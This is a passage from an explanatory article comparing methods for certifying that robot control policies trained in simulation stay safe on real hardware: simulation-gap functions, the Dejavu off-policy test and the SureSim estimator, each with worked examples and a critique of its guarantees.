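Another option is to measure the prediction error and have the controller treat it as a disturbance. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) defines a function γ(x, u) that gives an upper bound on the error of a simple mathematical model for each state x and action u. If the model predicts a position of 2.00 metres and γ is 0.05 metres, the controller has to be safe for every position from 1.95 to 2.05 metres.

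To find the function for a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, they chose a dense grid of states. For each state and action, they ran the Gazebo simulator for one step 1,000 times and compared the average result with the model's prediction. They then fitted a simple function that lies above all the differences and added margins for sampling error and for the states between grid points.

An earlier version of the method ignored randomness in the simulator, and its controller hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. The new controller hit none in 1,000. The stated guarantee is weaker than this result because it covers only the average path, and a robot whose average path passes half a metre from a wall may still hit it in some runs.

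The guarantee also has technical problems. The proof limits the chance of a misleading average for any one state and action, but the conclusion depends on all the averages being right at once, and the proof doesn't correct for how many there are. The stated probability of the guarantee is 95.95%, but the paper's formula gives about 57% with the printed settings. The fitted limit on the position error is about 0.11 metres per step, 11 times as far as the robot can move in that time. No controller could correct for errors that large, so some of the figures are probably misprints.

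The more basic limitation is that both sides of the comparison are models. The method measures the gap between a set of equations and Gazebo, and assumes that Gazebo is close to reality. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real systems to future work. The present procedure would be hard to carry out on a robot. The TurtleBot has 441 possible actions, so testing each one 1,000 times from even 100 starting states would take 44 million one-step trials. But a gap function describes the system rather than one policy, so engineers could reuse it after retraining.

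### Testing a new policy on an old policy's data

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, does not need an accurate simulator. It applies when a policy already known to be safe is running on the real system and engineers have trained a possible replacement in simulation. Dejavu uses data from the current policy's runs to estimate the replacement's cost on the real system before the replacement has acted there. Estimating one policy's performance from another's data is called off-policy evaluation.

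The calculation is a form of importance sampling in which the policy changes and the environment stays the same. Each recorded step gets the weight

(cumulative weight) = product of [candidate's probability of the action taken] / [current policy's probability of it],

with one factor for every action up to and including that step. Suppose the braking car's current policy brakes with probability 0.9 and coasts with probability 0.1, and a candidate brakes with probability 0.95 and coasts with probability 0.05. The current policy's crashes then give an estimate for the candidate:

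| How the car crashed | Share of recorded runs | Weight | Share for the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked twice, both attempts failed | 0.0324 | 1.114 | 0.0361 |
| Braking failed, then coasted | 0.0180 | 0.528 | 0.0095 |
| Coasted, then braking failed | 0.0180 | 0.528 | 0.0095 |
| Coasted twice | 0.0100 | 0.250 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 0.0784 | | 0.0576 |

The candidate would crash in about 5.8% of runs, compared with 7.8% for the current policy. The weights don't include the brakes' failure rate because the recorded outcomes already reflect how the real brakes performed. If the real brakes failed more often than the simulated ones, the table would have more crashes but the same weights. An inaccurate simulator may therefore produce a bad candidate, but it can't cause that candidate to pass the test.

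The current policy must have some chance of taking each action the candidate might take, since runs in which the car always brakes contain no information about coasting. The weights can also grow very large over a long run. Dejavu therefore penalises candidates during training for differing too much from the current policy, and caps each cumulative weight at about 2.7.

### A test that allows a check after every run

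Engineers can't know in advance how many runs the test will take, so Dejavu uses an anytime-valid test. Its error probability holds at every sample size, so engineers can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The test works like a series of bets. Scale the weighted cost of each run to a value Y between 0 and 1. To test whether the true average could be as high as m, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that costs will be lower. Each run multiplies the capital by

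1 + λ(m − Y),

where the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the result. If the true average is m or higher, the capital doesn't grow on average. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. If the capital does reach 1/α, the tester can conclude that the average is below m, no matter how many times anyone has looked at the data.

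With m = 0.1, a fixed stake of 0.5 and α = 5%, the capital has to reach 20. A run without cost multiplies it by 1.05, so 62 in a row are enough. A run with the highest possible cost multiplies it by 0.55, which takes about 12 cost-free runs to make up. Dejavu adjusts the stake based on how much the results have varied so far, and approves the candidate when it can rule out every average above the cost limit.

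The simulator's quality affects how long the test takes. When variation between runs is the main obstacle, halving the margin between the candidate's cost and the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. An overly optimistic simulator tends to produce candidates with little margin, which need more test data and may never pass.

### One error budget for all future updates

A deployed agent may go through many updates, so Dejavu sets a total error budget for the system's whole lifetime. Half is available for replacing the first policy, a sixth for replacing the second, a twelfth for the third and so on. These fractions never add up to more than one, however many updates follow.

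Two refinements let Dejavu reuse data and permitted error. After rejecting a candidate, it can test the next one on the same data, as long as nobody has used those data to train or choose the new candidate. After approving a candidate, it transfers that test's share of the permitted error to the next policy's tests. This is valid because a correct approval uses none of the permitted error. In the experiments, the permitted error was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe. The theorem then gives a probability of at most 10% that any policy ever deployed has an expected cost above the limit.

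Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, each with 20 random seeds. The "production" systems were also simulations, which they made harder than the training simulators. On IcyLake, for example, moves succeeded half the time in training but only 30–40% of the time in production.

| | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | run below a speed limit | reach goals among hazards | cross a lake without touching icy tiles |
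| Cost limit | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Production steps used, average | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
| Weight left after capping | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Dejavu stayed within its lifetime error limit on all three tasks. It also earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. One was SPiDR, with a penalty tuned for each production system, and the other was an approval test from 2015, which barely improved on the initial policy. An algorithm that trained directly in production earned the most reward but often deployed policies over the cost limit. Twenty seeds are a limited check, since even zero errors would show with 95% confidence only that the error probability is below 14%.

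The last row of the table shows a gap between the theorem and the experiments. The theorem assumes that no weight reaches the cap, which would make the average weight exactly 1. Lower values mean that capping removed part of the weight, which can make a candidate look safer than it is. If the missing 20% on HalfCheetahVelocity were spread evenly over the steps, it could hide up to 20 points of cost, four times the limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the deployed policies had costs in line with the guarantee in separate test runs. Still, the good results are experimental evidence and do not follow from the theorem.

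Dejavu also needs a lot of data. The running task requires 9.57 million steps, which is about 9,600 full runs, or 53 hours of operation at 50 steps per second. A fleet already in operation can supply this more easily than a laboratory with one robot. The runs must be independent and the real system must stay the same, but Tangri and Calliess note that many systems run continuously and change over time.

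### Pairing real trials with simulated ones

Engineers who can run the new policy on hardware only a limited number of times can use simulation to learn more from each trial. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, SureSim, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They observe that most robotics studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials.

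SureSim draws a large number of test situations at random, such as an object and its position on a table, and builds a simulated copy of each. The policy runs in all the copies. It also runs on the real robot in n situations chosen at random. If Yᵢ is the real result in situation i and fᵢ the simulated one, both between 0 and 1, the estimate is

(average of fᵢ over all situations) + (average of Yᵢ − fᵢ over the n pairs).

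The second term corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 78 times in simulation and 70 times in reality. The correction is −8 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 72%.

The correction makes the estimate right on average for any simulator, but the estimate is precise only if real and simulated results agree case by case. If they differ in 12 of the example's 100 pairs, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the real trials alone. Getting the same precision without simulation would take about 180 real trials. If they differ in 30 pairs, the standard error rises to 5.4 points, and the estimate is less precise than one from the real trials alone. A simulator with the right overall success rate can therefore be useless here if its trials succeed and fail in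 the wrong situations.

SureSim calculates its confidence interval with a betting method like Dejavu's. The interval contains the true average with the stated probability for any number of trials and any simulator, as long as the situations are drawn independently from the distribution that the engineers care about. A cautious version allots a quarter of the permitted error to an interval calculated from the real trials alone, to protect against a poor simulator.

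Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on two robot-arm policies, one trained for a single task and one adapted from the general-purpose model π₀ for several tasks. SureSim saved 20–25% of the hardware trials needed for a given precision. The researchers also report a case where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help. Both policies learned by imitation, but SureSim uses only the results of runs, so it would work the same way for a reinforcement learning agent. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the estimator to delicate manipulation tasks, with scores that can reflect partial success and scenes reconstructed from images.

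A saving of a quarter is useful when each trial takes a person several minutes, but it doesn't make rare failures measurable. Even if real and simulated results agree in all 100 pairs, the robot could still fail in up to about 3% of situations in a way that the simulator doesn't reproduce, at 95% confidence. Only more real trials would lower this limit.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Real data needed | What the guarantee covers | Premise left untested |
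|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, then hardware | none for the certificate, a few trials afterwards | violation probability in the simulator | the simulator behaves like the machine |
| SPiDR | none in theory, some trials to set the penalty | average real cost, if the penalty covers the gap | the simulators do not share a large error |
| Simulation-gap functions | none so far | average path in a detailed simulator | the detailed simulator is accurate |
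| Dejavu | thousands of runs of a safe policy | average real cost of every policy deployed | the real system does not change |
| SureSim | dozens of trials or more of the new policy | average real result in the tested situations | the tested situations match those in use |

The first three guarantees assume that a simulator is accurate, or at least close to reality, and none of these methods checks this assumption with enough real data to support a small violation probability. Dejavu and SureSim do not need the assumption because real runs determine their results, but they still depend on recording the right harms.

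Engineers can combine the methods. Tangri and Calliess point out that any training method, including SPiDR, can supply candidates for Dejavu. Using SPiDR would reduce the number of unsafe candidates the test has to reject. For a robot with no approved predecessor, engineers could train with SPiDR and then use SureSim in a fenced-off area, where a failure does little damage.
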